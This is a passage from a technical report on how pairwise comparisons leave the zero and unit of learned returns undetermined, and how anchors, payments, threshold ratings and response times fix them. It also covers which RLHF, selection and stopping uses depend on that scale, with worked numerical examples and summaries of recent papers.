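Comparisons do not determine the zero point or the unit of the returns, whatever the link function and however many labels we collect. An analyst can choose both by convention, but measuring them requires an anchor, a quantity whose value in return units we know from a source other than the comparisons.

### Conventions

Common conventions are to give the returns a mean of 0 or a variance of 1, to set the return of one reference trajectory to 0, or to make a list of weights sum to 1. Each narrows the set of equivalent fits without adding information. If we set the return of C to 0 and that of A to 1 in the running example, B gets a return of 0.6, β becomes 2.5, and every choice probability stays the same.

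A constraint on the returns is a convention if no choice probabilities could contradict it. Requiring a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is a convention, because any returns that are not all equal can be shifted and stretched to meet it. Setting C to 0 and A to 1 assumes only that A is better than C. Also setting B to 0.5 would be a claim that B is halfway between C and A, which is wrong here because B is at 0.6 according to the log-odds.

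Rescaling each person's returns to a variance of 1 is harmless within a single fit, but it can add an assumption when an analyst combines separate fits. Suppose one person's returns are 6, 4 and 1, and another person, who cares half as much about everything, has returns of 3, 2 and 0.5. Rescaling makes the two lists identical. An analyst who averages the rescaled returns across people therefore assumes that everyone cares equally about the outcomes, and can't confirm this from the labels.

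The model that Shen and colleagues use to personalise text combines a convention with some real assumptions. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of quality differences divided by a temperature T, so the choices determine only the ratio w/T for each weight w. Suppose the ratios are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. If the weights must sum to one, dividing the ratios by their total of 2 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a temperature of 1/2. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with a temperature of 1 would predict the same choices.

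Requiring the weights to sum to one is only a convention here, but Shen and colleagues also assume that no weight is negative, which could be false. A user who likes accuracy but prefers longer texts might have ratios of 1.5 and −0.5, which no permitted weights would fit. If the model allowed negative weights, the sum requirement could also fail, because ratios of 1 and −1 add up to zero and no rescaling can make them add up to one.

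The compared texts must also differ in enough ways. If the better text in every pair were ahead by one unit in both accuracy and brevity, the log-odds would always be (w₁ + w₂)/T, which equals 1/T because the weights sum to 1. We would learn the temperature but not the individual weights.

Shen and colleagues also divide each pair's quality differences by the largest one. A pair that differs by 0.2 in accuracy and 0.1 in brevity then looks the same as a pair that differs by 2 and 1. The model therefore predicts that a user will be equally decisive about both pairs, an assumption that repeated labels could refute.

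The sum-to-one convention suits these weights because they are the proportions in which to blend several language models, each specialised for one quality. The temperature plays no part in the blending. With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, users preferred their own blend to an equal blend in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

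### Two trajectories with known returns

Suppose we know the true returns of A and C, perhaps because a game has its own scoring rule for these two simple cases. Let H be any returns that fit the comparisons with β set to 1. The true returns have the form G = aH + b, and two known values are enough to find both constants:

a = (G(A) − G(C)) / (H(A) − H(C)),  b = G(C) − aH(C).

In the running example, the fitted returns of A, B and C, with C set to zero, are 2.5, 1.5 and 0. If A's actual return is 6 and C's is 1, then the scale is a = 5/2.5 = 2 and the offset is b = 1. B's return is therefore 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, and the judge's β is 1/2.

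A single known return fixes only the zero. If we know that C is worth 1, then B is worth 1 + 1.5/β, which could be any number above 1. Knowing only that A is worth 5 more than C fixes the unit but not the zero. A third known return tests the model. If C is worth 1 and A is worth 6, B must be worth 4, because it lies 60% of the way from C to A. A known value of 4.5 would show that something, such as the link function, is wrong.

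If the comparison graph has several components, each needs one known return, and one component needs a second to fix β. For example, if D's log-odds over E are 2 and β is 0.5, D's return is 4 higher than E's, so if E's return is 3, D's is 7. A dataset with comparisons only within each of 1,000 prompts would need 1,001 known returns, assuming β is the same for all prompts.

Errors in the known returns carry over to the other estimates. If C were really worth 2, the correct value of a would be 1.6, and an analyst who used 1 for C would overestimate every gap by 25%. Sampling error also contributes. With 100 labels comparing A and C, the log-odds of 2.5 and the estimate of β each have a standard error of 15%.

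Adding anchors to comparisons removes the constant k and the unknown scale, but it doesn't fix the step rewards, because even exact returns determine them only up to potential shaping.

Anchors are most useful when we know the returns in only a few simple cases, since we wouldn't need judges if we could state the return of any trajectory. Another option is to estimate β on a task with a known reward function and reuse it on a new task, as Ghosal and colleagues did. This assumes that the person is equally noisy on both tasks.

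### Payments

Money can provide the unit when options come with payments. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid operator that pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. People find it hard to state what a schedule change costs them, so the operator asks them to compare schedules.

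The model assumes that a household values an option at the payment minus the cost. Let G be the value of each option in euros before any payment, and let M be the extra payment that comes with A. Then

log-odds of A over B = β(G(A) − G(B) + M).

Each additional euro for A raises the log-odds of choosing A by β. Suppose the log-odds are 1 when the payments are equal and 2.5 when A pays €3 more. Then β = 1.5/3 = 0.5 per euro, and the gap between A and B is 1/0.5 = €2. We can also find the gap without calculating β, by raising the payment for B until the household chooses each option half the time, which happens when B pays €2 more. The payment difference is a known margin, so the method is another case of the theorem by Khorasani and colleagues.

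The main analysis by Landolt and colleagues treats β as known and sets it to 1, but an appendix describes how to estimate it. Households first compare schedules with equal payments, which determines their costs multiplied by β. They then choose between two offers of the same schedule with payments that differ by M. The costs cancel, so the log-odds of choosing the better-paid offer are βM. Dividing these log-odds by M gives an estimate of β, and dividing the first-stage results by that estimate gives the costs in euros.

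With β = 0.5 and a payment difference of €4, a household would choose the better-paid offer 88% of the time, and 100 such choices would give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 0.08. Landolt and colleagues prove that with K questions in each stage, the error in the cost differences shrinks roughly as 1/√K. The error bound is proportional to 1/β, so it is larger for noisier households.

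The second stage probably doesn't describe people's choices well. If two laundry schedules were identical except that one paid €4 more, nearly everyone would choose the one that paid more. The estimated β would then be far higher than the β that applies when people compare different schedules. Estimating β as 5 instead of 0.5 would make every cost look ten times too small. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of options would work in principle, and that they use identical ones to simplify the analysis. It seems safer to vary the payments for a pair of different schedules, because the comparison is then equally difficult when we measure β and when we measure the gap.

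This method also assumes that every extra euro is worth the same to a given household. Even if that is true, returns in euros don't show which household cares more. If a euro matters half as much to a rich household as to a poor one, and both care equally about their laundry, the rich household's gaps will be twice as large in euros.

Payments fix the unit but not the zero, since adding a constant to every G leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Landolt and colleagues fix the zero by separately assuming that an allocation has zero value to any household it leaves out.

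Households may also lie if the answers affect what they are paid. The final payments therefore follow the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a rule from auction theory that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Because the operator has only estimates of the costs, a household could still gain a little by lying, but this gain shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

### Judging responses against two thresholds

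A rater can judge whether a single response meets a fixed standard instead of comparing two responses. The standard then serves as a trajectory with a known return and no noise of its own.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* applies this idea to the version of Thurstone's model in which each response has its own mean return r and standard deviation s. Comparisons leave the zero of the means and the common scale of r and s open (Proposition 1), but judgments against two thresholds fix both (Proposition 2). Let the thresholds be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ below t₂. The probabilities that a rater's impression of a response reaches them are

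Φ((r − t₁)/s) and Φ((r − t₂)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to the two probabilities gives z₁ = (r − t₁)/s and z₂ = (r − t₂)/s. Subtracting one from the other eliminates r, so

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂),  r = t₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 2 and 5, and a response reaches the lower one 84.1% of the time and the higher one 30.9% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, so s = 3/1.5 = 2 and r = 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. With only the lower threshold, r = 6 and s = 4 would fit just as well.

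This solution doesn't use comparisons, but they still help in practice because they provide more data about the same means and standard deviations. The thresholds also apply to every prompt, so they remove the separate constant that each prompt would otherwise have.

We still have to assign numbers to the thresholds. An analyst could call them 0 and 1, which makes the distance between "acceptable" and "excellent" the unit of return. This works only if raters apply the same two standards to every response. If they are stricter about poems than about emails, the returns of poems will be too low. Using a known tie threshold as an anchor has a similar weakness.

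Existing datasets rarely include such ratings, so the researchers generated them from other models' scores. One version used scores from Skywork, a separate reward model, and two others used the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judges. The researchers set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of these scores. The unit of return therefore comes from the spread of another model's scores, not from the people who compared the responses.

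This doesn't match the theory, which assumes that the same noisy impression determines both the votes and the threshold labels. A response with a single fixed score also always gets the same two labels, so the intermediate probabilities that the formula requires must come from how the network generalises across similar responses.

The table shows how often models trained on two of the four datasets identified the better of two responses in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The models all started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model.

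| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and standard deviation, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

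The threshold labels helped, but these results provide little evidence that fixing the zero and the unit was the reason. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher return, and changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect that. The threshold labels also contain information about quality that the three models without thresholds never received. A fairer test would give the Bradley-Terry model the same information. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, however, the version with thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, lower than the 59.3% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref vote shares.

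In a simulation that tested the identification result more directly, the model with thresholds recovered the true means and standard deviations, whereas models trained only on comparisons did not. On real data, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated when the model had no thresholds and less so when it did, which suggests that the thresholds helped the network separate quality from disagreement.

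### What response times reveal

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so a judge's decision time could show how strong the preference is. The standard model of this is the drift-diffusion model, in which the judge accumulates noisy evidence about which trajectory is better. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate of κΔ per second, where Δ is the return difference G(A) − G(B) and κ is the drift per unit of return. Noise adds a variance of 1 per second. The judge chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at θ and B when it reaches −θ, and a more cautious judge has a higher θ.

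This model leads to the Boltzmann choice rule. Write μ for κΔ, and let x be the evidence so far. Over a short time dt, x changes by a normally distributed amount with mean μ dt and variance dt. The quantity exp(−2μx) is then multiplied by a random factor whose mean is

exp(−2μ² dt + ½ · 4μ² dt) = 1.

Its average therefore stays at its starting value of 1. When the judge decides, x is θ with probability p and −θ with probability 1 − p, so

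p exp(−2μθ) + (1 − p) exp(2μθ) = 1.

The solution is p = 1/(1 + exp(−2θκΔ)), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2κθ. A judge can therefore have a high β because κ is high, so differences in return are easy to see, or because θ is high, so the judge waits for more evidence.

The mean time follows from a similar argument. The evidence minus μ times the elapsed time is pure noise, with an average of zero. At the moment of decision, the evidence averages pθ − (1 − p)θ. If we record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is 2p − 1, and so

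θ × (mean choice) = κΔ × (mean time),

or

(mean choice) / (mean time) = κΔ/θ.

The log-odds give the product of κΔ and θ, and this ratio gives their quotient, so the two measurements together determine κΔ and θ. The table shows two judges who produce the same labels for A and B.

| | Slow judge | Fast judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Mean time | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
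| Mean choice / mean time | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Barrier θ | 1.47 | 0.74 |
| Drift κΔ | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The fast judge is half as cautious and gathers evidence twice as quickly, which the labels alone couldn't show.

We can use response times to separate caution from the speed of evidence, but not to find the unit of return. The slow judge's drift of 0.34 could come from a gap of 2 with κ = 0.17, or from a gap of 4 with κ = 0.085. If we multiply every return by a and divide κ by a, the choice probabilities and the distribution of response times stay the same. To find the unit, we would have to know κ or the size of at least one gap.

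Response times can reveal the relative sizes of gaps when labels cannot. If κ is constant but the judge is more cautious about some pairs than others, β varies from pair to pair, and labels alone give only the order of the returns. With response times, we can calculate κΔ for each pair, which gives all the gaps up to a common unit.

This doesn't work if κ varies. Evidence about a serious flaw that is hard to notice builds up slowly, so the choices and response times look the same as they would for two nearly equal answers. Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to detect. In the drift-diffusion model, they can do so only if people missed the difference because they decided too quickly.

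### Evidence from timed choices

Xing tested how much information response times contain, using the experiment with rotated bars from the section on judges with different temperatures. The gap between the bars ranged up to three levels in either direction. Across all participants' choices, each level added 1.14 to the log-odds of a correct answer.

One bit is the information we gain by learning the result of a fair coin toss. A single label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

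The figure for labels is tiny partly because, by design, large gaps favoured each side equally often, so one label for an unknown pair gives almost no information about the size of the gap. Repeated labels of the same pair would show the size of βΔ. The figure for response times is also small, since gathering one bit would take at least 29 decisions.

The average times roughly agree with the drift-diffusion model. For the largest gap, the log-odds are about 3.4, and the model predicts a mean decision time 55% as long as for equal bars, or about 1.2 seconds. If people spent about 0.4 seconds of every response seeing the bars and pressing the key, the prediction would match the observed 1.4 seconds. This check is only rough because it combines people with very different β values. It also shows that an analyst needs to allow for time that people don't spend deciding. Xing cautions that the task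 tests perception rather than preference.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, developed an estimator based on the ratio of mean choice to mean time. Let g be the model's prediction of this ratio for a pair, z the recorded choice (1 or −1) and t the response time. The loss for one decision is

(t/2)g² − zg.

Averaged over many decisions about the pair, the derivative with respect to g is (mean time) × g − (mean choice), which is zero when g equals (mean choice) / (mean time). The method doesn't require repeated decisions about the same pair if the model uses the same parameters for different pairs, and it doesn't require the times to follow a particular distribution.

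The estimator also works when the labels are unanimous, a case in which the Boltzmann model has no finite best-fitting gap in return. If a judge chose A over C five times out of five and took one second on average, the estimated ratio is 1 per second. If θ and κ are the same for every pair, the ratios are proportional to the gaps.

Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices from each person and used it to predict another 40. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and using response times made them more accurate than using choices alone. With response times included, people also appeared to give more weight to later rewards. That weight is a ratio between the values of later and immediate rewards, so estimating it doesn't require a unit of return.

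According to Echenique and colleagues, a 2025 method by Sawarni and colleagues uses the same ratio with a different loss function, and Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 2020 how to test whether choices and response times fit a drift-diffusion model. The test matters because the formula for the ratio assumes that the model is correct.

### Choices between lotteries

Lotteries over trajectories do not provide the unit, although economists often use lotteries to measure the strength of preferences. Suppose a judge compares B with a lottery that gives A with probability x and C otherwise, and judges the lottery by its expected return. Replacing every return G with aG + b, where a > 0, changes the lottery's expected return in the same way because the probabilities add up to one, so the same option is still better. This is the ambiguity in Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues.

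A noisy judge's choices involving lotteries don't fix the zero or the unit either. In the running example, a lottery with an 80% chance of A has an expected return of 5, which is 1 more than B's return. A judge with β = 0.5 therefore has log-odds of 0.5 for choosing the lottery over B. If the returns are instead 13, 9 and 3 and β is 0.25, the lottery's expected return is 11, which is 2 more than B's, and the log-odds are again 0.5.

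Lotteries can measure relative gaps without relying on the judge's mistakes. If a noiseless judge is indifferent between B and the lottery at x = 0.6, then B lies 60% of the way from C to A. The log-odds in the running example imply the same figure, 1.5/2.5, so lotteries can be used to check the logistic curve. Indifference at x = 0.7 would mean that the curve is wrong, or that the judge dislikes risk and doesn't go by expected return. A lottery with a cash prize would fix the unit in euros, but so would a payment without a lottery.

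## Which uses of a learned return depend on its zero or unit

An unknown zero or unit is harmless if every return function that fits the comparisons leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues use this as a general test of whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose. When the comparisons are between full trajectories, form a connected graph and share one unknown β, we only have to check whether replacing G with aG + b, where a > 0, changes the decision.

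| Use | Does the zero matter? | Does the unit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several trajectories | No | No |
| Ranking policies by expected return | No | No |
| Finding an optimal policy in the same environment | No | No |
| Training with a penalty for departing from a reference policy | No | Yes |
| Adding separately learned returns | No | Yes |
| Comparing trajectories from groups that judges never compared with each other | Yes | No |
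| Accepting every trajectory above a fixed return | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing an episode while further steps have positive reward | Yes | No |
| Generating more attempts until another isn't worth its cost | No | Yes |

### Choosing, ranking and optimising

Choosing the trajectory with the highest return doesn't depend on the return's zero or unit, because if G(A) is greater than G(B), then aG(A) + b is greater than aG(B) + b for any a > 0. The same is true of best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt with a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

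A policy is in effect a lottery over trajectories, so its expected return also changes from E[G] to aE[G] + b. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same. This is true even if each starting state or prompt has its own constant. A policy does not affect where it starts, so the constants add the same average amount to every policy's expected return.

If each policy produced the same trajectory every time, ranking the trajectories would be enough to find the best policy. When outcomes are random, the best policy also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, as in Knox and colleagues' example of a safe action and a risky one. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are sufficient for computing an optimal policy, but they make an exception for noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order of trajectories. A reward model that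 always picks the better of two trajectories could therefore still lead to a bad policy.

The environment must also stay the same. If a door was locked while judges compared trajectories, the comparisons contain no information about the rewards behind it, and a policy that can open the door may pursue rewards that nobody intended. Changes to the environment are a bigger problem for rewards inferred from an agent's optimal behaviour, which Skalse and colleagues prove can be completely wrong wherever the transition probabilities have changed (Theorem 4.2). This is because behaviour depends only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Trajectory comparisons avoid this problem because judges see individual outcomes.

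### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise the learned return alone. In the standard method, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes it, they also penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and let π₀(y) be the same probability for the reference policy. Training maximises

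Σ π(y)G(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from π₀. Many papers call the penalty weight β, but this report uses λ because β is the judge's inverse temperature.

The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(G(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the return, which gives G(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

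λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Adding a constant b to every return multiplies every exponential and Z by exp(b/λ), so the factor cancels and the solution stays the same. But the unit matters, because the solution depends on G/λ. Doubling every return has the same effect as halving λ, a relation that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also uses. The table shows the result for A and B if the reference policy produces each half the time.

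| Returns of A and B | λ | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of A over B | How often the trained policy produces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 12 and 8 | 1 | 54.6 | 98% |
| 12 and 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |

The judge's noise therefore affects the trained policy. An analyst who sets β to 1 recovers βG, so the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(βG/λ). With λ = 1, labels from the hasty judge (β = 0.5) multiply the odds of A over B by 2.7, and labels from the careful judge (β = 1) multiply them by 7.4, although the two judges agree on the returns. The factor of 2.7 equals the hasty judge's own odds of choosing A, so the policy trained on that judge's labels produces A 73% of the time and reproduces the judge's mistakes. With enough labels, we know the relative returns accurately despite the noise, so the noise is then no reason to stay closer to the reference policy.

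The unit also matters for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, which some methods add to encourage exploration. Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues implies that rescaling the rewards changes such an agent's policy unless the weight of the bonus changes too.

Kallus removes the dependence on the unit by fixing κ, the maximum divergence from the reference policy, instead of λ. Training then finds the policy with the highest expected return within that limit. Doubling G doubles every policy's expected return but doesn't change which policies are allowed, so the same policy remains optimal. In the table, the policy that produces A 88% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.33 from the reference. When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, training with κ = 0.33 still leads to this policy, and the corresponding λ doubles from 1 to 2.

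Someone still has to choose κ, and the comparisons don't determine its size. Kallus also limits the average divergence over all prompts, which removes the effect of the unit only if all prompts share it. If judges were noisier on some prompts, the fitted gaps for those prompts would be smaller, and the policy would use more of the allowed divergence on the others.

### Hidden weights in a sum of returns

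Developers sometimes learn separate returns for different qualities and add them up. Suppose a robot can make a delivery in two ways, X and Y, where X is faster and Y is smoother. One judge compares deliveries only on speed, with β = 0.5, and another compares them only on smoothness, with β = 1. The developer wants to give both qualities equal weight and sets β to 1 for both judges.

| | Speed | Smoothness | Sum |
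|---|---|---|---|
| True lead of X over Y, in a common unit | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Fitted lead of X over Y | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

X is the better delivery, but the fitted sum is higher for Y. The judges' β values act as hidden weights, so smoothness counts twice as much as speed. The fitted sum ranks X above Y only if the speed judge's β is more than two thirds of the smoothness judge's. The offsets don't affect the ranking, because they add the same total to X and Y.

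More labels of the same kind would not reveal the error, because each fitted return predicts its own judge's choices perfectly. Dividing each return by its standard deviation replaces the hidden weights with other arbitrary ones. For example, if the deliveries in the dataset hardly differ in smoothness, tiny differences in smoothness would count as much as large differences in speed.

A better remedy is to have people compare some deliveries overall and to fit

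log-odds = w₁ × (fitted speed lead) + w₂ × (fitted smoothness lead).

If an overall judge has β = 0.5 and cares equally about the two qualities, the log-odds for X over Y are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Weights of 1 and 0.5 reproduce this, since 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The developer needs at least two pairs with different trade-offs to find both weights. The overall judge's β multiplies both weights, so it doesn't affect which delivery is better.

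Averaging returns over prompts can also introduce hidden weights if each prompt has its own noise level, as in the model of Khorasani and colleagues. Suppose one policy is better by 3 on a prompt with β = 0.5, and another is better by 2 on a prompt with β = 1. The fitted average favours the wrong policy, as in the delivery example, which has the same numbers. Comparisons rank policies correctly by expected return only if β is the same for every prompt.

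### Choosing among responses to different prompts

Developers also use reward models to select training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Within-prompt comparisons don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards. These constants don't affect best-of-n sampling, but they can change which responses a developer keeps from the pool.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this kind of selection on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the responses, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. The highest-scoring 30% of responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

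Part of this improvement comes from choosing well within each prompt. To isolate the effect of the constants, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had each reward model score other responses to the same prompt and subtracted the average, which leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. The original scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better responses, even in the models trained on comparisons, presumably because of how those networks generalise. Subtracting the average discards this information and can favour the best of four bad responses over the worst of four good ones.

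In a training experiment, ratings supplied the offset for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. One version of a small reward model learned both the differences between ratings for the same prompt and each prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the second version ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% vs. 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.118 lower. A third version, trained with the averages shuffled between prompts, also selected worse responses than the first, so the benefit came from having the right average for each prompt. It's less clear whether better selection leads to better language models, since a preliminary test found no difference after training on the selected data.

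### Thresholds and stopping

A rule that accepts every trajectory with a return of at least 5 accepts only A if the returns are 6, 4 and 1. If they are 13, 9 and 3, the rule also accepts B. The threshold must change with the zero and unit, from t to at + b. A rule that accepts any trajectory better than a reference trajectory needs no such adjustment, because it uses only the order of the returns.

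A threshold may not carry over to new data, even with the same reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their dataset. For five of the six models, these thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of the responses in a related dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of the increase could come from better responses in HelpSteer2 rather than a shift in the zero, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

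The zero also matters when an agent decides whether to continue an episode, if the designer assumes stopping is worth zero. If each further step has a true reward of −0.5 but the learned rewards include an undetected bonus of 1 per step, continuing seems to be worth 0.5 per step and the agent never stops. Comparing episodes of different lengths would reveal the bonus, as explained in the section on offsets.

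Deciding when to stop generating responses is different, because the best response so far provides a natural reference point. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new response as a box that costs c to open and contains a random return v. If the distribution of v is known, the best rule is to stop at the first return that reaches a threshold τ, where

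E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

At the threshold τ, the expected improvement from one more response equals its cost. Adding b to every return also raises τ by b, so the rule stops at the same response.

Doubling the returns without doubling c changes the decision. For example, if v has an exponential distribution with mean μ, the expected improvement over a threshold τ is μ exp(−τ/μ). The rule chooses τ so that this equals c. A response then reaches the threshold with probability exp(−τ/μ) = c/μ, so the rule generates μ/c responses on average. With c = 0.01, this is 100 responses if μ = 1, and 200 if the unit changes so that μ = 2.

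Kalayci and colleagues found that typical returns differ greatly between prompts, so a single fixed threshold would not work. Their method estimates a benchmark κ for each prompt, usually the return that only 1% of the language model's responses exceed. It then converts a return v into an estimated probability that a user would accept the response:

2 / (1 + exp(κ − v)), or 1 if v is above κ.

Comparing responses with a benchmark response removes each prompt's constant, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark is any good. If every response to a prompt is bad, the method still accepts the least bad ones. The formula also depends on the unit. A response 0.5 below the benchmark has an acceptance probability of 0.76, but doubling all the returns lowers this to 0.54. A developer who required 0.75 would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

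In tests with 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, this method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n sampling to reach target acceptance probabilities of 0.75 or higher. The acceptance probabilities came from the reward models, so the tests don't show whether real users would accept the responses that often.

### Normalising, tuning and calibrating

Many training systems subtract the average score in each batch of responses and divide by the standard deviation. As *Reward Bias Substitution* explains, the subtraction has almost no effect on the policy, but the division changes the effective penalty weight to λ times the standard deviation. With this normalization, doubling all the returns makes no difference. But the standard deviation depends on the policy's current responses. If the responses become more alike during training and the standard deviation falls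 from 2 to 1, the effective penalty weight falls from 2λ to λ, even though λ is fixed.

Other methods normalise scores separately for each prompt or task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to the trajectories of software-engineering agents within each task, and centres them because training uses only their relative values. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such conventions, including GRPO, a training method that normalises scores among responses to the same prompt. Setting a separate zero for each prompt does no harm, but GRPO in its usual form also divides by each group's standard deviation. This gives every prompt its own unit, so training can treat small differences on one prompt as equal to large ones on another.

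Developers can also try several values of λ and keep the policy whose responses people like best. This works whatever the unit is, because changing λ produces the same range of policies as changing the unit. But the chosen λ is valid only for that reward model. A new model trained on noisier labels will have smaller gaps, so the old λ will keep its policy closer to the reference. Tuning λ also can't correct the hidden weights in a sum, since λ applies to the whole sum.

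Calibration compares the model's predicted choice probabilities with held-out choices. Suppose that among pairs for which the model predicts a probability of 88.1%, judges choose the predicted winner 73.1% of the time. The model is overconfident, because the predicted log-odds are 2 and the observed are 1. Halving all its scores corrects this for these pairs.

Good calibration confirms the differences in βG for the judges who made the held-out choices, but not the differences in G. This is enough for the acceptance formula of Kalayci and colleagues, which depends only on a choice probability, but not for adding returns. In the delivery example, both fitted returns were perfectly calibrated, and their sum was still higher for the wrong delivery.

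If all the held-out choices are between responses to the same prompt, calibration also leaves each prompt's constant undetermined. A filter that should reject unacceptable responses to any prompt therefore needs another kind of label as an anchor, such as judgments of whether individual responses are acceptable.
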